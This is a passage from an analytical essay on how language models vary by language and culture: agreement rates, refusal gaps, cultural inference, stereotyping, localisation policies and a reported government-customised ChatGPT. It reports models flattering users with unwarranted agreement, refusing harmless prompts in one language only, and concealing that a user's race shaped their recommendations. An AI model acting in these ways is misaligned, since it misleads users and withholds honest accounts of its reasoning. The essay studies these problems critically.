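Reducing agreement can also go too far. Suppose that in a third language, C, 80 of 100 users are right, and the model agrees with 40 of them and with one of the 20 who are wrong. Its unwarranted agreement rate is 5%, the lowest of the three languages, but it contradicts half of the users who are right. Equalised odds would reveal this problem because it compares agreement both with users who are right and with users who are wrong. Speakers of language B in the earlier example were also worse off in this way, since the model failed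 to agree with 10% of those who were right, compared with 5% in language A.

Bluntness can lower people's confidence without making them better informed. In Naveed and Fain's experiment on policy questions, confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6% of those with the default one. The questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, have no settled answer, so nobody can say whether the lower confidence was an improvement.

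Models can also be more cautious in one language than in another. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, each in English and Swahili. A typical prompt named a group and had the model fill in what its members are "known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

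Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives 17.8% as the refusal rate for "Black person", but this appears to be that group's share of all refusals (30 of 169). If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 prompts about a Black person, or 60%.

The refusals also affect another finding in the paper. On race and ethnicity, the share of GPT-5.2's completions that contained a stereotype rose from 39% in English to 51% in Swahili. The published statistics are consistent with 600 prompts per language, so the English total seems to include the 104 refusals. If none of those contained a stereotype, leaving them out raises the English share to about 47%, and chance could explain the remaining four-point gap. GPT-5.2 may therefore have stereotyped people about equally often in both languages when it answered.

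Google Translate produced the Swahili prompts, and native speakers found systematic errors in them. Zhang and colleagues say that the difference in refusals does not depend on translation quality. That seems too strong, since a model may fail to recognise a group when the translation gets its name wrong. Still, mistranslation is unlikely to explain why 4,900 prompts produced no refusals.

It is less clear which users the model treated worse. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the prompts were harmless and the refusals were mistakes, English speakers got worse service. But a prompt that asks what a racial group is known for invites a stereotype, so some of the refusals were arguably sensible. The lack of refusals in Swahili might also mean that GPT-5.2's safeguards work less well in that language. To find out, researchers would have to compare its replies to clearly harmful requests in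 both languages, which this study did not include.

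## Why the language of a message is a poor guide to the user's culture

Defending unequal agreement as cultural adaptation requires two assumptions, and the evidence gives little support to either. The first is that the language of a message shows which culture its writer belongs to. The second is that the model has an accurate picture of what people in that culture want. A developer who accepts both could argue that a model that praises more in Arabic and corrects more in Russian treats users as the people around them would.

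Models can link language to culture without anyone designing them to. In training text, Hindi mostly appears alongside Indian names, prices and customs, so a Hindi prompt makes these more likely in the reply. A developer can also build in the link deliberately, for example by instructing a model to be more deferential in Japanese. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that language becomes the default signal because every message is written in one, while users often leave out their health system, local guidelines or beliefs. A medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

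Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, describe how a model should ideally use such signals:

*P*(*y* | *X*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *X*, *B*) *P*(*B* | *X*).

Here *X* is the conversation so far, *y* is a possible answer, and the sum runs over every background *B* the user might have. The model should weight each background by its probability given the conversation. People of many backgrounds could write a message in Arabic, so a model that answers for a single imagined Arab user fails to account for the others.

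Miao and colleagues tested models on units of measurement, which have a standard answer in most countries. In English conversations with users from ten countries, the models identified the country about 80% of the time from one clue, such as the name of a shop, and almost always from two. Even with two clues, they often answered in the wrong units unless the prompt told them to work out the user's background first. In a small follow-up with translated conversations, the language alone made the country easy to identify, but that result depends on which countries the test includes. Japanese, Korean and Hebrew each match only one of the ten, but outside the test a message in French could come from Dakar, Geneva or Paris.

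### An Indian engineer writing in English

An engineer in Pune might write to a chatbot in English, the language of her degree and her job. If she asks when the tax year ends, a model that assumes she is American will tell her 31 December, but India's tax year ends on 31 March.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions of this kind, without saying where the user was. In English, the models favoured American answers and neglected those for South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. The test probably doesn't count India as an English-speaking country, because it targets places with at least a million native speakers of a language, and few Indians speak English as their first language.

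The problem also occurs in languages other than English. Models tended to favour places with more speakers, so French questions often got answers for France and seldom for Haiti or Mali. In the 11 other languages, the models gave the American answer in 50% of replies, although that answer matched the local one only about 26% of the time. Most often they added it to a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of replies they gave it instead of the local answer. One reply in Spanish gave the emergency number as 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain. Dialect can narrow down where a user is from, as with the regional variants of Spanish and Portuguese discussed earlier, but many people write in a standard form.

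When a model guesses from the language of a message how much criticism the user wants, its reply contains nothing the user could look up to check that guess, as they could with an emergency number.

### A Moroccan and a Saudi writing in Arabic

Stating one's country helps less in Arabic than one might expect. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) had 26 models answer 864 survey questions for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts told the model to imagine being a person of a given nationality, and others asked how an average person of that nationality would respond, so the models didn't have to guess the country.

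All 14 Arabic-speaking countries received the same answer on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. Switching from English to Arabic also reduced the spread of answers between these countries, by 33.5% when the prompt asked about an average citizen and by 15.7% when the model had to imagine being one. A Moroccan and a Saudi who both say where they are from may therefore get more similar answers in Arabic than in English.

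The average answers of two countries on a four-point scale can easily round to the same number, so the 66.5% isn't an error rate. But the human surveys show real differences between these countries, and accuracy fell slightly as the models' answers converged. In Arabic, the match with survey averages dropped by 0.016 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the prompt. The paper's headline loss of 0.050 appears to give Arabic, Persian and Turkish equal weight, so it overstates the loss for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues can't tell whether the models understand these cultures less well in the local language or handle the language itself less well.

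In three models, researchers found a feature that activates on nearly every Arabic prompt, whichever country the prompt names. No feature tracked a single country nearly as well as this one tracked Arabic. This could explain the convergence, although the researchers' measure tends to favour labels that cover many prompts. The effect also varies with training. The spread fell by 52% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% for ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic.

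*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a compatible result from different data. In a survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then estimated the average rating in each named society. The differences they estimated between societies averaged 43% to 49% of the measured size. The models were also often wrong about which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

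For 16 societies and 30 of the 150 scenarios, the team repeated the test in the language of the local survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. To check whether the added variation was accurate, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The added variation matched the survey better than the English estimates did in two models, but not in the other two.

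Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide the clearest comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. A model can answer differently in Turkish and German, but it can't infer from Arabic alone whether a user is Algerian or Saudi. The survey participants were not representative of their societies, and on average 70% were students. But GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about students, so the make-up of the sample probably doesn't explain the models' errors.

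### Migrants and people who mix languages

People who have moved between countries may get advice suited to the wrong one. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, leaving out cultural details. They put each request to five models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, ten times per language. After translating the replies into English, they had another model assign each to one of six cultures. That model matched most replies to the culture associated with the original language. A Hindi speaker in Toronto who asks how to start a business might therefore get advice meant for someone in India.

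The labels limit what this shows. The choices were English/Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American and Jewish, with no neutral option, so a single mention of rupees could determine the label of an otherwise general reply. The labels also build in the assumption being tested, since many people who write in Hebrew are not Jewish, and "African" covers a continent where most people don't speak Swahili.

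Jain and Chopra's second test avoids this difficulty. They translated more than 750 factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions, and the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, varied significantly with the language. Adding random text to the questions did not produce comparable variation. The language of a question therefore affects which facts about a place the model gets right, as well as which place it assumes.

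Prompting a model in a particular language doesn't make all its responses fit the associated culture. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts on tasks from cross-cultural psychology. Models asked in Chinese to create landscapes included 10.7 objects on average, compared with 8.9 in English. This fits research suggesting that East Asians pay more attention to context. But in a task about how concepts relate, the prompt language did not have the expected effect.

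A user's culture is also harder to infer when they write in a second language. If a Syrian nurse in Germany writes in German, the language matches the laws and institutions around her, but a model can infer little from it about how she likes to receive criticism. She may also write more formally or more simply than a native speaker, and models that treat polished writing as a sign of expertise, as some do, may misjudge hers.

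Some people use several languages every day. The students Bush and colleagues observed in Curaçao and Aruba used more Creole or Spanish when the topic turned to local food and culture. A change in their language did not indicate a change in their background.

Some people combine languages in one message. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on the customs of Igbo speakers in Nigeria, with prompts that included full Igbo and a mixture of Igbo and English. GPT-4o mini did slightly better in full Igbo than with the mixture, so adding English, its stronger language, did not help. The test also distinguishes customs in two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi, because people who share a language and a country can still have different customs.

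### Separating language from country

A test of whether a model follows the user's language or country has to vary the two separately. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a manager's bad decision. The users came from ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without the sentence "I am from [country]." Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

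When messages in both languages named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which wasn't statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that GPT-5.4 follows only the stated country goes too far, because its shift was about two thirds the size of Gemini's. After correction for testing three models, Gemini's result is no longer significant either, and Claude's is borderline. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a local language pushes every model towards local values.

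Naming the country seemed to matter more than the language of the prompt. In English, all three models gave more collectivist advice when the prompt named a country, though the comparison sets nine countries against a baseline that used only the United States. Language alone isn't enough to identify a user's culture. For example, Nigeria's local-language prompts were in English, so a Nigerian who doesn't name the country sends the same text as an American. Across all versions of the prompt, the advice for Nigerians was 1.85 points more individualist than Nigerian survey answers, the largest gap of the ten countries.

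Even a named country is an unreliable guide. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in six countries. The table shows the total distance between the models' answers and people's answers, with lower numbers meaning a closer match.

| Country | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, country named | DeepSeek V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek V3.1, country named |
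|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 | 52 | 98 |
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |

Naming Japan in the prompt brought DeepSeek's answers much closer to Japanese answers but made almost no difference to GPT-5's. Naming France moved DeepSeek's answers further from French ones. When the prompt named Iran, GPT-5's answers were closer to those of people in China (a distance of 84) than to those of people in Iran (203).

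### Knowledge, stereotype and the individual user

Cultural knowledge is accurate information about how common a practice or belief is in a group. Stereotyping means applying a generalisation about the group to one person without checking, and the generalisation may be exaggerated or out of date. The fact that many Indian families help to choose a spouse is cultural knowledge. If a model treats a woman writing in Hindi as though she wants her family to choose her spouse, it is stereotyping her, even if its information about Indian families is accurate.

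Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (*Stereotype or Personalization?*, 2024) studied this in the United States with about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. If a user only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation, the models recommended places where more people of that group studied or lived. Dialect alone affected the choice of places much less, but it changed how the models described them. When users had the same concerns about cost, the replies stressed part-time work more to Black users and lenient admissions more to Hispanic users. When users asked whether their race had influenced the recommendations, the replies did not disclose that it had.

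Japan was the only country where the models' advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the advice reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan, but the benchmark probably exaggerates the gap. It assigns Japan a 5, the most individualist score possible, on divorce and religion, which cover four of the ten dilemmas. On these dilemmas, the advice could only match the benchmark or look too collectivist. With a benchmark of 4 on those four, the overall gap would be about 0.03. The paper repeats the analysis without the marriage and gender dilemmas, but this still includes two of the four.

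Models also capture some cultural differences better than others. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, they were best at distinguishing societies' norms about kissing and flirting, and poor at distinguishing norms about ordinary behaviour such as talking. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. Norms about how to disagree with someone may be as thinly documented as those about talking, which would leave a model little basis for choosing a culturally suitable tone.

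Even perfect knowledge of a group's average would leave a lot unknown about the person asking. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models' answers to survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all of them European. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely a person's answers matched a model's. Adding 15 personal traits, such as education, income and religion, raised this to between 28% and 43%. A chatbot could never get these details from the language of a message. Even with them, most of the variation remained unexplained, though some of that is presumably noise in the survey answers.

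Researchers disagree about how much nations matter to people's values. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who defend nations as powerful cultural units. The answer depends partly on which questions are used. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions about personal values than on the wider set, which included political and social opinions. Someone's country may therefore be a better clue to their politics than to how they would like a chatbot to treat them.

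### What to use instead of language

Location works best for facts that depend on where someone is, such as emergency numbers, tax dates and units. Using it takes no effort from the user, but the provider has to collect or infer personal data, which could be dangerous for a refugee or a dissident. It also fails for travellers, and it doesn't show what tone the nurse in Germany prefers. Miao and colleagues' results raise another privacy concern, because a shop and a phone number can reveal a country the user didn't mean to disclose.

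Asking users about their culture is more accurate than guessing and lets them decide what to reveal, but it requires an extra message each time. A model should therefore ask only when the answer would change its reply. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a question involves values on which cultures may differ, and a chatbot could run a similar check before asking. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) found that people in every country surveyed considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result. This finding only indirectly supports asking, because the survey was about how AI represents cultures.

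In an emergency, asking the user a question would waste time, and a short list of phone numbers by country would be better. But Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the more answers models listed, the more they favoured the American one, and that models trained to follow instructions listed more answers than their untuned versions.

Stated preferences work well for tone. A user can set a chatbot to be blunt without revealing a nationality, and only has to do it once. This also avoids using a country label, which shifted the responses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek unpredictably. Some people will still want to state their background, and developers can train a model to apply it consistently in every language. Many others will never open the settings, so they will get the default.

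Nobody has shown that a **neutral default** exists, though one would need no data or effort. With no country named, both models in the table were far closer to American answers than to any others. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society, three of their four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These estimates weren't especially close to the norms Americans reported in the survey, so the default reflects the models' picture of the United States more than the country itself.

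Such a default makes more work for users it doesn't fit. In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, white users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while users from other groups had to disclose more about themselves to get personalised recommendations.

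## What should stay the same and what may change with culture

Even if a model knew where each user lived and how they liked to be spoken to, its developer would still have to decide which parts of a reply this knowledge should change. A user in Lagos needs a different emergency number from a user in Lyon and may prefer a different tone, but selling a box for less than it costs loses money in both cities. Separating substance from manner settles only part of the question, because substance includes facts, verdicts and moral positions, and the case for keeping these the same across cultures is stronger for some than for others.

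### Four layers of a reply

A reply to the user with the meal kits can have four layers. The first is facts, such as what a box costs and what it sells for. The second is a verdict on the user's plan, in this case that it can't work at that price. The third, if present, is a position on contested values, such as whether a parent should risk the family's income to start a business. The fourth is the reply's manner.

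Facts should stay the same because a false statement misleads people in any language. Some facts differ between countries, but two people who ask about the same country should get the same answer. The choice of which facts to include can vary more, since no reply can include everything and a teacher in Tallinn may well want examples from Estonian history. But a model can mislead with true statements, for instance by describing how popular meal kits are and leaving out what they cost to make. A reasonable limit is that no version should omit a fact that would change the user's decision.

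The same plan in the same market has the same prospects, so a model's verdict shouldn't depend on the user's language, though it may depend on their circumstances and aims. Resigning is riskier in a country without unemployment benefits, and an owner who wants to employ relatives may accept a lower profit than one who wants to attract investors. A model can ask about these differences. If two users have the same circumstances and aims, a kinder verdict for one of them is less accurate.

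Giving everyone the same answer is harder to defend on contested values. Any single position reflects some group's values, and the defaults of current models lean towards American answers. A company in San Francisco has no obvious authority to decide how much adult children owe their parents. But adapting to each country by telling people what most of them already believe flatters the majority and is least useful to those who disagree. Developers can avoid much of both problems by using the same procedure everywhere. The model would set out the main positions, help users apply their own values, and keep a few fixed limits, such as never helping one person to coerce another.

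The case for cultural variation is strongest for a model's manner, and in some languages a uniform manner isn't possible. Korean verb endings express the speaker's relation to the listener, so a model can hardly write a Korean sentence without choosing a level of politeness. The argument for some uniformity is that manner can affect substance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. A very gentle reply may also leave the reader unsure what the verdict was.

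### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

OpenAI's rule for localisation is close to the distinction between substance and manner. According to its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may affect language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented".

OpenAI sets limits, which it calls red lines, on every deployment of its models. It will not allow them to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion, manipulation, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy. For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI adds that people should have easy access to trustworthy information critical to their safety. If the law requires OpenAI to leave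 something out, it will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It will also identify in replies any information it has added.

Telling users that an answer leaves something out helps them a good deal, because they can then look for it elsewhere. Without that notice, the answer looks complete. But the notice helps less in a country where other sources are censored too.

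The rule also has exceptions. OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lets localisation override only "guidelines", the weakest kind of instruction, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A law can therefore change which facts a user sees. The commitments on localisation and marking also cover only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require developers who build on its models, and organisations that administer ChatGPT accounts, to follow them. A ministry with its own version would still have to respect the red lines, which forbid manipulation but don't mention balance.

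The division between tone and facts is too coarse even for OpenAI's own example. In Estonia, the company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. A curriculum affects more than tone because it determines which topics students learn, yet few people would object to using a local one. The same announcement calls for AI that reflects "cultural norms and values", which are neither tone nor facts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains some of this reticence. The company doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would mean judging morality at a very broad level.

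Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to express, includes warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how these should vary across languages. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation it measured is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked better in some languages than in others. Anthropic thinks finding out would require understanding and weighing the perspectives of the people who speak those languages. It suggests interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and comparing the answers with the values Claude expressed.

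OpenAI's rule restricts deliberate changes, while Anthropic found differences that it hadn't chosen. A provider could follow OpenAI's rule strictly when localising a model, and the model could still praise weak business plans more in Hindi without anyone having decided that it should.

### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

Some governments want a model's content to change as well as its tone. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported in February that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials said the fine-tuned model was for the country's government. People familiar with the project expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and thought it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot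 would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

That last claim comes from one unnamed person and describes a hope, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The company does have a commercial reason to be accommodating. An investment company that G42 backs bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

Of the reported requests, the dialect would change the chatbot's manner, the restrictions would remove facts, and a political line would change its positions on contested values and probably the balance of facts as well. OpenAI would break its own rule if it offered such a chatbot directly to consumers. A version for officials may fall outside the rule, although officials who used it to draft policies or answer the public would pass its slant on to other people.

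The global version of ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told only that the request violates the law. Such a notice would fulfill OpenAI's promise to tell users when an answer is missing, but it wouldn't answer the question.

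Later news is about other projects. *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists agreements on government services, energy, investment and education. In a first pilot, AI will help check food import applications, and officials will make the final decisions. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior official who dates the partnership to early 2026. It remains unclear whether the customised chatbot is in use and, if so, what political line it takes. In November OpenAI also announced a partnership with Chile's government covering public administration, civil servants' skills and start-ups. Work like this requires local knowledge but not a political line.

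### Universal rights and local norms

These policies touch on an older disagreement about whether any values hold for everyone. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. The final 1948 text permits marriage only with the free and full consent of both spouses, whatever the local custom. In 1999 the association adopted its own declaration in support of human rights. OpenAI takes the universalist side in its red lines, which start from the principle that human safety and human rights are paramount.

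Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) make a pluralist argument in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They varied features such as a chatbot's name, emojis and friendliness, and found that people in different countries reacted differently to the same design. They concluded that AI governance must move beyond "universalist approaches". Their findings support flexible rules for a chatbot's manner, but they are not evidence about whether facts or rights should vary.

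The case for pluralism is strongest when a provider presents its home country's values as neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that generated text reaches every part of society, so even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. This applies as much to a model with unexamined American defaults as to one adapted for the UAE.

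The argument for adapting to a culture is much weaker when applied to adopting a government's values. A government can differ sharply from the culture it claims to represent, and most UAE residents are foreign nationals. People within a culture also disagree with each other, and the official or majority view often suits those who already have the most power. Universalists, however, have to explain who decides what is universal. A short list of limits is easier to justify than a full set of moral opinions, and this is a reason to keep the fixed part of the values layer small.

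### Whether soft words carry the same verdict

A model can express the same verdict differently in each culture, but this works only if readers can tell what the verdict is. Where people usually criticise indirectly, a local reader may clearly understand "it might be worth looking at the price again" to mean that the plan is bad. A blunt reply translated literally could sound insulting there, and the reader might put it down to hostility and ignore it. Someone used to blunt criticism could mistake the soft sentence for a minor suggestion.

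The problem can arise even within English. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on something such as a presentation. Each scene gives the speaker's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and the speaker's goal, which is to be informative, kind, or both. When choosing from eight set phrases, people who wanted to be informative about a poor performance often picked a direct one such as "it was bad". Language models sometimes used softer wording.

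In a second experiment, people and three large models wrote their own feedback. The models used hedges and other distancing phrases more than people did, even about good performances. Readers could therefore miss criticism that is too soft, or mistake hedged praise for criticism. Zhao and Hawkins didn't test what readers understood but recommend doing so, including across cultures. Their evaluators preferred the models' feedback to people's in 66% of comparisons, so asking people which reply they preferred would not have revealed a misunderstanding.

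A better check is to ask readers what they believe after reading a reply. In a **same-belief test**, readers in two languages see replies to the same plan in their own language and then judge the plan. The replies may differ in manner if both groups reach the same correct belief about the plan.

Anthropic's example of one business plan in Hindi and Russian shows how this could work, with the meal kits again as the plan. A soft reply praises the user's care and suggests looking at the price before resigning, since each box costs €14 and sells for €12. A blunt reply opens by stating that the plan loses €2 a box and can't work. Translators prepare both replies in both languages. Readers then rate the plan's chance of making a profit as it stands, from 0 to 10. The right answer is 0. The table shows two possible outcomes with invented figures.

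| Readers and reply | If Hindi readers recognise the soft criticism | If Hindi readers take it as minor advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, soft | 1 | 5 |
| Hindi, blunt | 1 | 1 |
| Russian, soft | 5 | 5 |
| Russian, blunt | 1 | 1 |

In the first outcome, a developer could use the soft reply in Hindi and the blunt one in Russian without misleading either group. In the second, doing so would leave Hindi readers far too hopeful, even though both replies contain the same prices. Each group sees both replies because nobody should assume in advance which tone suits which language.

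Averages can hide a split between readers who understood and readers who didn't, so it would help to count how many readers would still resign. Researchers should ask readers separately what verdict the model gave on the plan and what they think of the plan themselves. If a reader understands the verdict and rejects it, the reply hasn't misled them. Another group that reads only the plan would show whether the two language groups already differed before reading any reply.

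A harder problem with the test is that people with no stake in a plan may notice a veiled rejection that its hopeful owner misses. People also may not apply human conventions to a chatbot. Someone who would hear a refusal in a colleague's faint praise might take the same words from a machine literally. Until there are results, it is safer to state the verdict once in plain words ("at €12 the plan can't work") and adapt the rest of the reply. In the American experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone didn't change the effect of the verdict, but that may not hold everywhere.

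### A question about disputed islands

South Korea controls a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and the Japanese call Takeshima, and Japan claims them. A user who asks in Korean or Japanese which country they belong to should learn both facts and each side's main arguments. The order of the names can vary, but a reply should include both, because using only one suggests a position. A model doesn't have to rule on sovereignty, but if it does, it should give the same answer in both languages rather than tell each side what it wants to hear.

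Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested five models on this dispute and three others. China and Japan dispute the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, and Korea and China dispute the legacy of Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom. The fourth dispute concerns Japan's sexual enslavement of Korean women during the Second World War. They asked about each dispute in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, using four formats: an open question, a request to judge the matter in a role such as a historian's, a true-or-false statement and a forced choice between two countries. Each model therefore got 64 questions. The models were GPT-4 and four small ones, developed mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English.

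The Korean model, Bllossom, mostly favoured Korea whatever the language. Excluding open-ended questions, it took Korea's side in 29 of its 36 answers on the three disputes that involve Korea. The Chinese model, Qwen1.5, was less predictable. On Goguryeo, also excluding open-ended questions, it sided with China in all six of its Korean and Chinese answers, but with Korea in four of its six Japanese and English answers. Its position therefore changed with the language, but its answers in Korean contradicted the usual Korean view.

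Much of this did not show up in answers to open questions. Bllossom's answers to 12 of the 16 open questions were neutral, evasive or irrelevant, compared with 2 of the other 48. For Qwen1.5, the figures were 9 of 16 and 5 of 48. So a model can look balanced in ordinary conversation but take sides when a user asks for a straight answer. Kim and Kim leave open whether the restrictive questions reveal an existing leaning or help to create one. The models are also old, and each gave only one answer per question.

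Giving equal weight to two governments' positions isn't always accurate. Historians have documented the enslavement of women during the war, so an answer that sides with Korea may be correct, and treating the matter as open would misstate the facts. But informed people can disagree about which legal argument about sovereignty over the islets is better.

The same test applies to a version customised for a government. Iran has controlled the island of Abu Musa since 1971, and the UAE claims it. An Emirati version could discuss Abu Musa in the local dialect and still present both countries' cases. Giving only the UAE's case would change the substance of the answer.

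### A family's say in a marriage

Suppose a 27-year-old woman tells a model that she wants to marry a colleague, but her parents object and she doesn't know what to do. Her country's law determines whether she needs anyone's consent, so the model may have to ask where she lives. What she should do depends largely on how she weighs her parents' approval against her own wishes, and people disagree deeply about how much weight that approval deserves.

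When a woman writes in Hindi about a choice between what she wants and what her parents want, telling her to follow her heart isn't neutral. Jeripity Venkata found that models' advice on such dilemmas was more individualist than survey answers in most of the countries tested. But it would be stereotyping to tell her to respect her parents because she wrote in Hindi. Weighing the perspectives of Hindi speakers, as Anthropic proposes, doesn't determine which advice to give, because her parents are Hindi speakers too.

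Local norms are still useful information for her. If families like hers often cut off contact after such a marriage, the model should tell her so before she decides, whichever language she uses. But a norm's popularity doesn't show that she ought to follow it. In a good reply, the model would ask what matters most to her, describe the likely consequences and perhaps suggest a relative who could mediate. It could refer to her parents with the customary respect.

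The requirement of consent should not change with culture. In an arranged marriage, the family proposes a match and the couple can refuse it, whereas in a forced marriage at least one of them can't. If a user's message suggests that someone may force her to marry or hurt her, the reply should explain how to get help, whatever language she writes in and however common the practice is where she lives.

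The same-belief test needs to change here because there is no single correct verdict. A developer could instead check whether women who state the same priorities get the same advice in both languages. The developer could also write prompts from the father's point of view to see whether the model also agrees with him.

### Whether models follow local manners

Adapting manner is only worthwhile if models can do it well, and a study in Korean gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Too Polite to be Human* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes 12 situations that call for sympathy, such as a father announcing his retirement or an acquaintance complaining about English lessons. Forty native speakers chose the most fitting of four replies or wrote their own, and each model completed the same task 40 times. Three of the replies came from a person or were edited from a person's, and they averaged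 about 9, 14 and 25 words. The fourth came from an AI system and averaged about 43 words.

The Korean speakers preferred long replies between parents and children and shorter ones between friends, especially close friends. Most models chose the long AI-written reply more often than people did, which Park and colleagues call over-empathising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to people's choices, with a correlation of 0.52, while GPT-4o's was 0.12. Larger models weren't consistently better. Extra Korean training, tested on four models, never raised the correlation by more than 0.02. Models did worst when the relationship was ambiguous, as with a friend who isn't very close.

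The most effusive reply was also the longest, the last of the four and the only one by an AI, so a model might have picked it for any of these reasons. In the replies written for the study, models averaged about 41 words and people about 8, which shows that the models were wordy but not necessarily too emotional. When asked what made AI replies awkward, participants mentioned overreaction and a lack of attention to context. The extra warmth that Anthropic measured in Hindi and Arabic might match what speakers of those languages expect, or it might seem as excessive to them as the long replies did to many Koreans.

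In their first experiment on how people react to a chatbot's manner, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes in one of their country's main languages. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. When explaining their impressions, people mostly mentioned practical things such as the flow of the conversation, how fast the chatbot replied and whether it understood their perspective, while hardly anyone mentioned consciousness or a soul.

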